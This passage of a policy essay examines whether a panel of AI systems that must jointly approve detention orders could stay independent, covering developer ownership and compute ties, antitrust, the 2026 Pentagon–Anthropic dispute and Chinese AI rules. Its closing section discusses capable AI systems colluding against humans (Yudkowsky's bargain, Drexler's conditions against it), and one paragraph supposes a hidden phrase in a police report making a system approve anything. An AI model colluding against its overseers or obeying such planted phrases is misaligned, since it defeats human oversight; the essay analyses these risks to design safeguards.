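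In January 2024, the FTC began a study of the early ties, examining the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, its staff noted that the partnerships had involved more than $20 billion of investment and that all three cloud companies also developed AI models. The staff found that the cloud companies had, to varying extents, "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" (quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships*, 2025). Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned in the agency's announcement that such partnerships could create lock-in and reveal sensitive information. The report did not forbid anything, and Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) considered its significance uncertain once the Trump administration had taken office.

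The sums have since grown much larger. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other suppliers bought $26 billion of stock at the same time. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion of that, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Microsoft also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the latter's reorganisation in October 2025, and Nvidia had first invested in OpenAI a year earlier. Google bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015, and SpaceX now owns the developer of Grok.

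A panel of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would include two developers that Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in, and one developer that owns part of another.

Amazon's and Google's stock in Anthropic carries no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company created this non-voting class mainly for business partners, and the shares generally gain a vote only when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A company that the seven co-founders organised has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

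This is partly reassuring for the organiser, because Google can't vote for a more lenient Claude. But the same arrangement leaves the decision to a few founders, and ordinary shareholders could not outvote them if they gave in to a minister.

### Rivals that sell each other computing power

Outside companies have more leverage over Anthropic through supply than through shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, regardless of how much computing power it uses. Google and Amazon also resell Anthropic's models. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers might put competitors' needs first when they allocate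 computing power, and might learn things about Anthropic that help their own models.

Fixed commitments on this scale can make a developer less willing to give up revenue. Google can also tie $30 billion of its investment in Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). But one panel contract would hardly affect whether a company of Anthropic's size met those targets, and Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion, so it could afford to lose the contract.

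Google and Amazon would hurt themselves by cutting Anthropic off, because they would lose a huge customer and reduce the value of their shares in it. SpaceX is in a different position because it trains Grok in the same data centres from which it rents computing power to Anthropic, according to its own filing, quoted by Willison (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

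The companies later expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, across two agreements. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) that either side could first give notice on one agreement in January 2027 and on the other in March. Some of the replacement capacity Anthropic has ordered still depends on other companies' financing, buildings or permits. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could therefore leave before the replacement is ready.

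Google also rents compute from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, according to Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026). SpaceX thus supplies two of its competitors in AI development. Personal hostility has not stopped the trade. *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that SpaceX may receive up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic, although SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has publicly attacked Claude.

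If a supplier of computing power cut off a developer, the developer's system could still serve on the panel. The panel could keep a fixed copy on its own machines, since answering a few hundred detention requests takes far less computing power than serving millions of customers. But the supplier could threaten the rest of the developer's business until the developer agreed to make the next version less strict.

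A legislature that wanted to exclude dependent developers would first have to find their ties. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and counted 18 ties between Anthropic and those partners, but both companies named each other in only four cases. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai. A disclosure rule for panel members would need to cover suppliers and lenders as well as shareholders, and apply to companies that have not sold shares to the public.

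### When the same investors own every rival

Economists have a theory of how shared ownership might weaken competition without a secret deal. A manager who serves only his own company's shareholders tries to take customers from rivals. But if the main shareholders also own the rivals, they gain nothing when a customer moves from one company to another, and they lose money in a price war. The manager may then compete less hard simply because his owners don't push him to.

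The theory turns on both ownership and control. For two companies, A and B, it gives the weight that A's manager places on a dollar of B's profit:

weight = Σ (control of A × share of B) / Σ (control of A × share of A)

Each sum runs over A's investors. Suppose a fund owns 20 per cent of both companies, and a founder who owns no shares in B holds the other 80 per cent of A. If control matches ownership, the weight is (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.06, so A's manager counts a dollar of B's profit as six cents. If thousands of small investors hold the 80 per cent instead, their terms in the lower sum almost vanish and the weight rises to nearly 1. The fund still owns only 20 per cent of A, but the weight is almost what it would be if the fund ran the company. Whether funds have that much influence is one of the main points in dispute.

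For Anthropic, the formula confirms the value of considering Google's financial stake separately from its voting rights. Google's non-voting shares give it no control, so they give Anthropic's managers no reason to care about Google's profits. They do give Google a reason to care about Anthropic's profits, because Google gets 13.4 cents of every dollar Anthropic gains. If Gemini's refusal moved $100 million of profit to Anthropic, Google would recover $13.4 million through its shares, so refusing would cost Google slightly less in an open market.

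Google's 13 per cent stake in Anthropic also makes it more expensive for Google to embarrass Anthropic. Lichtenberg values the stake at about $147 billion, so a scandal that took 1 per cent off Anthropic's share price would cost Google about $1.5 billion on paper. Google would be unlikely to win that much business by advertising that Gemini had refused an order that Claude approved. An opposition party has no comparable financial stake in the government it criticises.

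### The airline study and its critics

The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied American ticket prices from 2001 to 2014, when large fund managers owned shares in several competing airlines. Regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage of the market and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American guidelines at the time presumed that a merger would probably increase market power if it raised the score by more than 200 points in an already concentrated market. Accounting for shared owners raised the score on airline routes by about ten times that amount.

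They compared the same routes over time and found that fares rose as common ownership did. On the average route, fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. To reduce the chance that something else explained both changes, they also studied the fund manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which combined two sets of airline shares for reasons unrelated to ticket prices, and found the same relationship.

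Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reached the opposite conclusion about the same industry in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The concentration score combines shareholdings with the airlines' market shares, which can move with fares for many reasons. The paper found that the correlation came from the market shares, not the shareholdings. The results also depended on assumptions about who controls an airline in bankruptcy, which several airlines went through in those years. Across many industries, *Common Ownership and Competition in Product Markets* (2021), by Andrew Koch, Marios Panayides and Shawn Thomas, found no robust link between common ownership and either profits or prices.

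Some evidence supports the theory's account of how shared owners might affect competition. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz reported in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023) that in industries with more common ownership, executives' wealth depends less on their own company's performance. Executives with less to gain from beating rivals might compete less, even though no shareholder has asked them to. Still, the evidence that common ownership raises prices looks too contested to base a statute on.

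It is even weaker evidence about refusals. An airline's owners care about its prices every day, whereas a refusal to approve a detention barely affects profits unless somebody retaliates. The direction of the effect is also unclear. A fund that owned all three developers would lose little if a refusal moved a contract from one to another, so it might accept the refusal. It would lose more if the ministry punished the whole industry, and might therefore prefer developers that avoided quarrels. A panel would learn more by asking who can change a developer's decision and what that person stands to lose, which a list of shareholders alone can't show.

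### Whether the developers may talk

Competition law helps a legislature that wants the developers to stay rivals, but it also limits how far they may cooperate on safety. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

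The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will need more evidence than similar statements by four executives on the same day, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone doesn't establish an agreement.

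Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though he did not think the government needed to take part in them. Altman replied that the companies didn't have to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant one, because the companies could use it to collude.

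A company that slows its AI development alone may fall behind, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not pace its development unless the whole industry does. By contrast, a developer on a panel that requires unanimity can block an action by itself, so it does not need to arrange its refusals with anyone. American law has long allowed a company acting alone to choose its customers.

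Joint refusals are much riskier. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers said better pay would help their clients. Three developers that agreed to refuse all detention requests until the ministry paid them more would be doing much the same thing. The law would then rightly protect the state from the panel, since nobody gave these companies the power to jointly stop public business for money.

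A panel still needs some coordination. The three systems must accept the same file format, meet the same deadlines and use the same definition of "approve". A statute could set these requirements, so that each developer follows a public rule instead of making a private agreement. A court or standards agency could consult the developers in open meetings, with records that the organiser's lawyer could read.

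Testing is harder to separate in this way, because finding a joint failure requires running the whole panel on the same cases. If the developers tested together, each would learn how strict its rivals' systems were. An executive who found that his system refused twice as often as the others might relax it to please the ministry. One who learned that a rival's system refused nearly everything might relax his own and let the rival take the blame, as in Diekmann's dilemma. The developers might also fix a shared mistake with the same new training examples, and so give their systems another common source of error.

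An independent tester would avoid most of these problems. It could run all three systems, tell each developer only about its own system's mistakes, and report the joint failure rate to the legislature and the courts. The developers would not need a waiver to talk to one another, but they would have less chance to learn from one another's failures. A shared security flaw is the clearest case for an exception. If one developer discovers that a hidden phrase in a police report makes its system approve anything, the others need to know within hours, and a waiver limited to such warnings would give them little to collude about.

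## Whether a government can bring all the developers into line

A developer with a secure seat on the panel and good reasons to refuse may still give way if the government can hurt it badly enough elsewhere. If the government can do that to all three developers, they will act like a single company and the minister will get his approvals. The closest thing to a test of this came in the United States in 2026, when the Department of Defense demanded the same terms from four AI developers and one refused.

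### Four suppliers and one demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). For some time Anthropic's Claude was the only one of the four companies' models in the military's classified systems, through a partnership with the data company Palantir. The other three ran on unclassified systems, where their developers had lifted the usual safeguards, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

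Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack computer networks, but excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputes.

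On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore treating Claude as both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

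Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut the company off within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". No deal followed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

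The three rivals moved to replace Anthropic. In February a senior official told Axios that one of them had already accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level, and another source identified it as xAI. Officials expected OpenAI and Google to follow, though people close to the talks were less certain. One official admitted that the dispute with Anthropic helped set the tone for them. OpenAI announced a deal as the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. By the end of August, versions of ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

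Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools altogether, in a story Prensa Libre published as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The report came about a month after the 180-day limit the Pentagon set in March had expired.

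The Pentagon also wanted AI models that would rarely refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's expanded contract that asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, which published the article, obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A separate document shows that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number on 6 February. OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the signed contract doesn't contain it, and the Pentagon also denies agreeing to it. A government lawyer confirmed that the version containing the clause was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. The clause is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI supplied one.

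### What each side argued

Anthropic gave a different reason for each exclusion. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, given the harm a mistake could do. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a programme could be lawful and still do serious harm. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

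The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what soldiers may do, and that a military can't argue with a supplier over individual uses, before or after the fact. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. An officer facing a swarm of incoming drones has no time for that call. Hegseth also objected to company vetoes on democratic grounds, complaining of "unelected tech executives". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

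The Pentagon's case is stronger for weapons than for the surveillance of Americans, because surveillance can usually be delayed until a dispute is settled. The word "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the executive's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows, and they approved the secret surveillance that began after September 2001.

A customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it. Hegseth's announcement went much further, and would have required a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude for its payroll. Neither side's argument justifies that requirement. The courts had to decide how much of the announcement the law allowed.

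### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had misapplied a law about sabotage by adversaries to a company that openly disagreed with them.

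Much of her ruling is about how the government's argument changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't access it, change it, shut it down or see what soldiers ask it. The government then argued that Anthropic might send a poisoned model as the next update. By then it had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other developer's "black box".

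On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Two of them had leaned that way in May, when one called Claude "a fundamental black box" during oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

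The two rulings conflict more in their reasoning than in their effect on the Pentagon's purchases. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The appeals court let the department keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors build. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban on unrelated business and the president's order to other agencies.

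On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expects the judges to agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in mid-November.

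A minister could use the appeals court's reasoning to try to remove any developer from a panel of AI systems, because every developer can influence the models it trains and none can fully explain how its models reach their answers. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A statute requiring concurrence would have to keep a developer's system on the panel after a security designation until a court had examined the evidence and agreed.

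### Replacing the seat, the version or the rule

The dispute tested how a government buys AI, not how a concurrence rule would work. It began with Anthropic declining to sign a contract, not with Claude refusing an order, and no law required Claude's approval for any military action. The two excluded uses were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and nobody has shown what Claude would have done if an officer had asked for either use.

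The case does show why the number of required approvals matters. The Pentagon needed only one system for each job, so with three willing suppliers it could do without Anthropic. If the law had required all four suppliers to agree, Anthropic's refusal alone would have stopped the action. To go ahead, the government would have had to replace Anthropic, obtain a more compliant version of Claude, or change the rule.

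Replacing Anthropic took a little over seven months. Claude had become part of many systems, and a senior official conceded beforehand that removing it would be massively disruptive. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude in the war against Iran days after the ban. When the replacement was nearly complete, Palantir's technology chief claimed that it had made no operational difference (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir had carried out part of the change, so he had reason to describe it as painless.

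A panel member would be much easier to replace, because it reads a file and returns a verdict, and a substitute could begin the next morning. The seven months came from engineering work, whereas a panel would have to get its protection from law. The case gives little assurance of that protection, since neither court stopped the Pentagon from choosing a different supplier, though neither had before it a statute that gave Anthropic a fixed term.

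A government's easiest route seems to be obtaining a more compliant version of a model. Before the dispute began, Anthropic made a separate model for national security customers, called Claude Gov. The public version of Claude has a safeguard that can interrupt harmful activity as it happens, whereas the one in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The Pentagon now also has ChatGPT Mil, and xAI launched a line called Grok for Government on the day of its 2025 award.

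Some of these changes are sensible. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model suitable for its mission. An agency that studies diseases needs answers that the general public shouldn't get, and a ministry could reasonably ask for a system that doesn't refuse every prompt that mentions riots.

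A target for the refusal rate is more dangerous, because it counts correct refusals as failures. Suppose a ministry sends a system 1,000 requests, of which 100 are abusive, and the contract allows the system to refuse no more than 2 per cent. Even a system that recognised every abusive request would have to approve 80 of them. If all three developers signed the same clause, their systems could meet it by approving the same 80. A contract that measured only false refusals, on cases with known answers, would address the ministry's legitimate complaint without requiring systems to approve abusive requests.

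Changing the rule was the quickest of the three routes in this case because the rule was only a purchasing policy. Hegseth changed it with a memorandum, and the president extended the result to the whole government with a post on social media. If the rule had been a statute, they would have needed Congress to change it. Changing a statute is the hardest route for a government without a loyal majority, but fairly easy for a government with one. A minister who could quietly obtain more compliant versions of the AI systems would have no reason to try to change the law.

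The dispute also shows that a secure seat does little to protect a developer that has other business. Anthropic's own Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred corporate customers wrote to ask what the ban meant for them. In the earlier calculation, a developer that refused risked only its panel contract, but here the threatened loss was at least ten times the contract. Anthropic still refused, which its founders could do because they control most of the votes, but a legislature shouldn't count on every developer doing the same.

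A statute could forbid the government to punish a panel member through its other contracts, but proving a breach would be harder. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written in public, including the president's "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance". A minister who said nothing and let unrelated contracts lapse would leave a judge with much less evidence.

### Pressure on every developer at once

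A government can punish one developer as a warning to the others. It can also change the terms for all of them at once, and it may not need to threaten anyone.

On 23 July 2025, nine days after the Pentagon announced its four awards, Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order responds to episodes such as Gemini's images of racially diverse German soldiers, and much of it is hard to object to. Under the order, models should be historically accurate and acknowledge uncertainty, and a vendor can comply partly by disclosing its standing instructions to the model. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor must pay to remove the system.

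The difficulty is who decides what counts as neutral. The order itself calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, which is one side's view in a current political dispute. If a system refused to approve the organiser's detention and mentioned her right to protest in its written reasons, an official who disliked the refusal could call it partisan. Even if such accusations rarely succeeded, a developer that feared having to pay for its system's removal might train the system to leave such reasons out, and then to give them less weight. All its competitors would have the same incentive, because they would face the same order.

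The more recent measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and a group of AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

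Those commitments don't specify how a system should answer a minister. A rule that each developer must record every change to its models and let an outsider inspect the record would make it harder to plant secret loyalties, while leaving Google's and Anthropic's systems free to disagree about the organiser. But a rule that systems must accept a minister's statement that a case is urgent would settle part of every verdict in advance.

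Even a modest rule requiring the systems to defer to a minister could do great damage. If three systems each wrongly approve 10 per cent of abusive orders, and their errors are independent, all three will approve only 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that every system must approve any order the minister certifies as urgent, and that he certifies 30 per cent of the abusive ones. The panel would then approve all of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest, or about 30.1 per cent of abusive orders. That is about 300 times as many as before, even though each system still reviews uncertified orders just as carefully.

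Common safety standards can make the systems less independent of each other without anybody intending it. If one audit firm tests all six companies with the same questions, all six will train their systems to pass, and anything the questions don't cover may become a shared blind spot. The internal controls due in January would help protect a model from a rogue executive if they require several people to approve changes to it, but they would give a government office influence over every system if they require that office's approval. Using different auditors for different developers and publishing the standards would reduce both risks.

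### Where every developer passes the same test

China shows how far a state can go in bringing competing developers into line. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, damages national unity or harms the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

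A technical standard of February 2024 turned these duties into a test. A developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. The developer must keep another 500 that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of those. Testing for both kinds of error is a better design than demanding minimal refusals, but the state decides which answers count as errors.

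Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have separate staff, owners and methods, and they undercut one another's prices. Their systems would probably still give much the same answer to a question about an organiser's right to call a strike, because each company needs permission from the same authorities to operate. They would answer a question about bridge design more independently. The number of competing companies is therefore a poor measure of a panel's independence on the subjects that sensitive state actions raise.

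This kind of alignment is easier to undo than a shared error that nobody has noticed. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version that answered questions the original avoided. Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model, including a ministry that wants it to avoid such questions.

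No American measure goes as far as the Chinese rules. The neutrality order covers only what the government buys, the Accord is voluntary, and Anthropic fought the Pentagon in open court while selling Claude to the public. But the American government has shown that it can reach all the leading developers at once through purchasing, and supply-chain law lets it penalize those that resist.

### What held the government back

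The courts had the largest measurable effect. Lin's first order came 27 days after the president's post and let other agencies and contractors keep using Claude. Without it, Anthropic might have lost much of its business with customers who also sold to the government. But the courts did not keep Claude in the Pentagon. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

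If a minister had removed a panel member, the organiser would be the one at risk, and a judge might give her liberty more weight than a company's revenue. Speed would also matter more, because after 27 days she would have served nearly all of a thirty-day detention. The panel's statute should therefore keep the original member in its seat while a court hears the dispute.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, although their employers were competing for its work. Axios reported that executives might fear another staff revolt like the one over Project Maven. Perhaps that fear led them to secure better terms in private, but it did not keep either company's models out of the Pentagon.

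The government's desire for good AI may have mattered as much as the protests. In April 2026, while government lawyers were defending the designation, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at computer security. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. A developer has leverage that a court can't give it if it offers something nobody else can supply. That leverage lasts only as long as the developer's lead, which among the top developers is now months or less. It also wouldn't help a panel member, because reading detention files takes no rare ability.

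Developers' published rules for their models ought to help, because outsiders can compare them with what a system does. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. That is close to what a panel needs, but the constitution covers Anthropic's general public models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A published rule helps the organiser little unless it governs the version the ministry runs and an independent tester can check that it does.

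The Intercept's lawsuit led OpenAI to state publicly that it had never agreed to minimal refusal rates, so a later contract showing otherwise would now hurt the company. The relevant documents remain heavily redacted. A statute could require publication of any contract term that affects what a panel member refuses, and let the rest stay secret if necessary.

### A seat for a foreign developer

Every developer in the Pentagon's contest was American, so the same president could put pressure on all of them. One obvious remedy is to include a non-American developer, such as France's Mistral or a Chinese company, among those whose systems must agree. Threatening to cancel American contracts would have little effect on a company without any.

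Washington can also press foreign developers by restricting their access to American cloud services or to the advanced chips that most of them train on. A developer's home government can press it too, and may have its own views about the organiser. European law would not necessarily help a European company resist. The European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). It also excludes national security, and a minister would probably describe an emergency detention as a national security matter.

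In most countries, the developers would be foreign. If Denmark used a panel of systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a Danish minister could not threaten the companies with the loss of billions, so he would find it harder than an American president to make them comply. But the president might be able to make all three comply, and Denmark would then have given the American government a say in its policing. An open-weight model on Danish computers would remove the danger that a foreign supplier cuts off the service, provided that somebody other than the minister controlled the computers.

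Choosing developers from different countries makes it harder for one government to force an approval. If all three systems must approve, one developer beyond the government's reach is enough to prevent it. If only two must approve, it takes two such developers. However, a foreign government with influence over one developer might use that system's veto to protect its own agents, which is another reason to let a judge overrule refusals.

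## Whether the systems would side with one another

Madison worried that two branches of government might combine against the third. On a panel that must be unanimous, the corresponding danger is that all the AI systems combine against the people they are meant to protect. Systems can share an error without coordinating, but some researchers expect very capable ones to cooperate deliberately and act as one party towards humans, even if bitter rivals built them. If they did, secure seats and separate developers would do little to help the organiser.

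### A bargain that humans can't join

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) considers a world with 20 superintelligences, which are systems far more capable than any human, all with different goals. Yudkowsky thinks the natural outcome is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity", rather than keep one another in check as some people hope.

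Yudkowsky argues that each system would get more from an agreed share of the future than from a fight it might lose. An agreement is only worth making if the others will keep it, and he expects superintelligences to work out whether they will by reasoning about one another's code. They might not need to exchange messages, because each could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough. Humans can't reason reliably about such code, so they can't tell which promises to believe and can't take part.

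Yudkowsky illustrates this with two systems that people have set against each other. One designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The other checks the designs and secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. The checker accepts because half is better than nothing.

Systems with different goals could still strike this bargain. If each values the whole universe at 1, half of it at 0.5 and nothing at 0, both gain 0.5 by agreeing. The gain disappears only if their goals are exact opposites, so that whatever one wins counts as an equal loss to the other. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods give developers enough control to build such a pair. Others have replied that systems with different goals are rivals in the long run, and that one might prefer a human ally.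 He answers that humans would be poor allies because they can't predict what the systems will do. If humans could predict this, they could make a deal with a single system and wouldn't need rivals to watch it.

### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler, the engineer who suggested early on that AI systems could control other AI systems, thinks collusion between them is far from inevitable. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates an argument he had published years before, that collusion gets harder as the number of participants grows and as they differ more in knowledge, role and incentive. Engineers can create these conditions, and often have other reasons to. For example, a company that wants reliable answers may already ask several different systems and use others to look for mistakes.

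The two men argued about this online in 2022. Drexler said that dismissing a promising design because intelligent systems would surely find a way to collude was handwaving, and that it called for "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and accepted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would fail to cooperate. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so he doesn't have to defend every arrangement. He seems right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable. But a legislature needs to know whether its own panel is one of the safe arrangements, and his conditions give a mixed answer:

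| Condition | Collusion is harder if | The detention panel |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are many | There are three |
| Effect of one defector | The whole plan fails | One refusal blocks the order |
| Background and aims | They differ | The developers differ, but their training data overlaps |
| Communication | Channels are few and narrow | No system receives the others' answers |
| Type of decision | Each system decides once and observes little | Cases are separate, unless the ministry attaches past verdicts |
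| Knowledge of the situation | The systems lack it | The statute is public, so they may all know how the panel works |

Drexler also wants systems to have opposing jobs, with some proposing plans and others attacking them, but a panel gives every member the same job. A statute could come closer to his design by adding a nonvoting system whose only task is to find the strongest arguments against each order.

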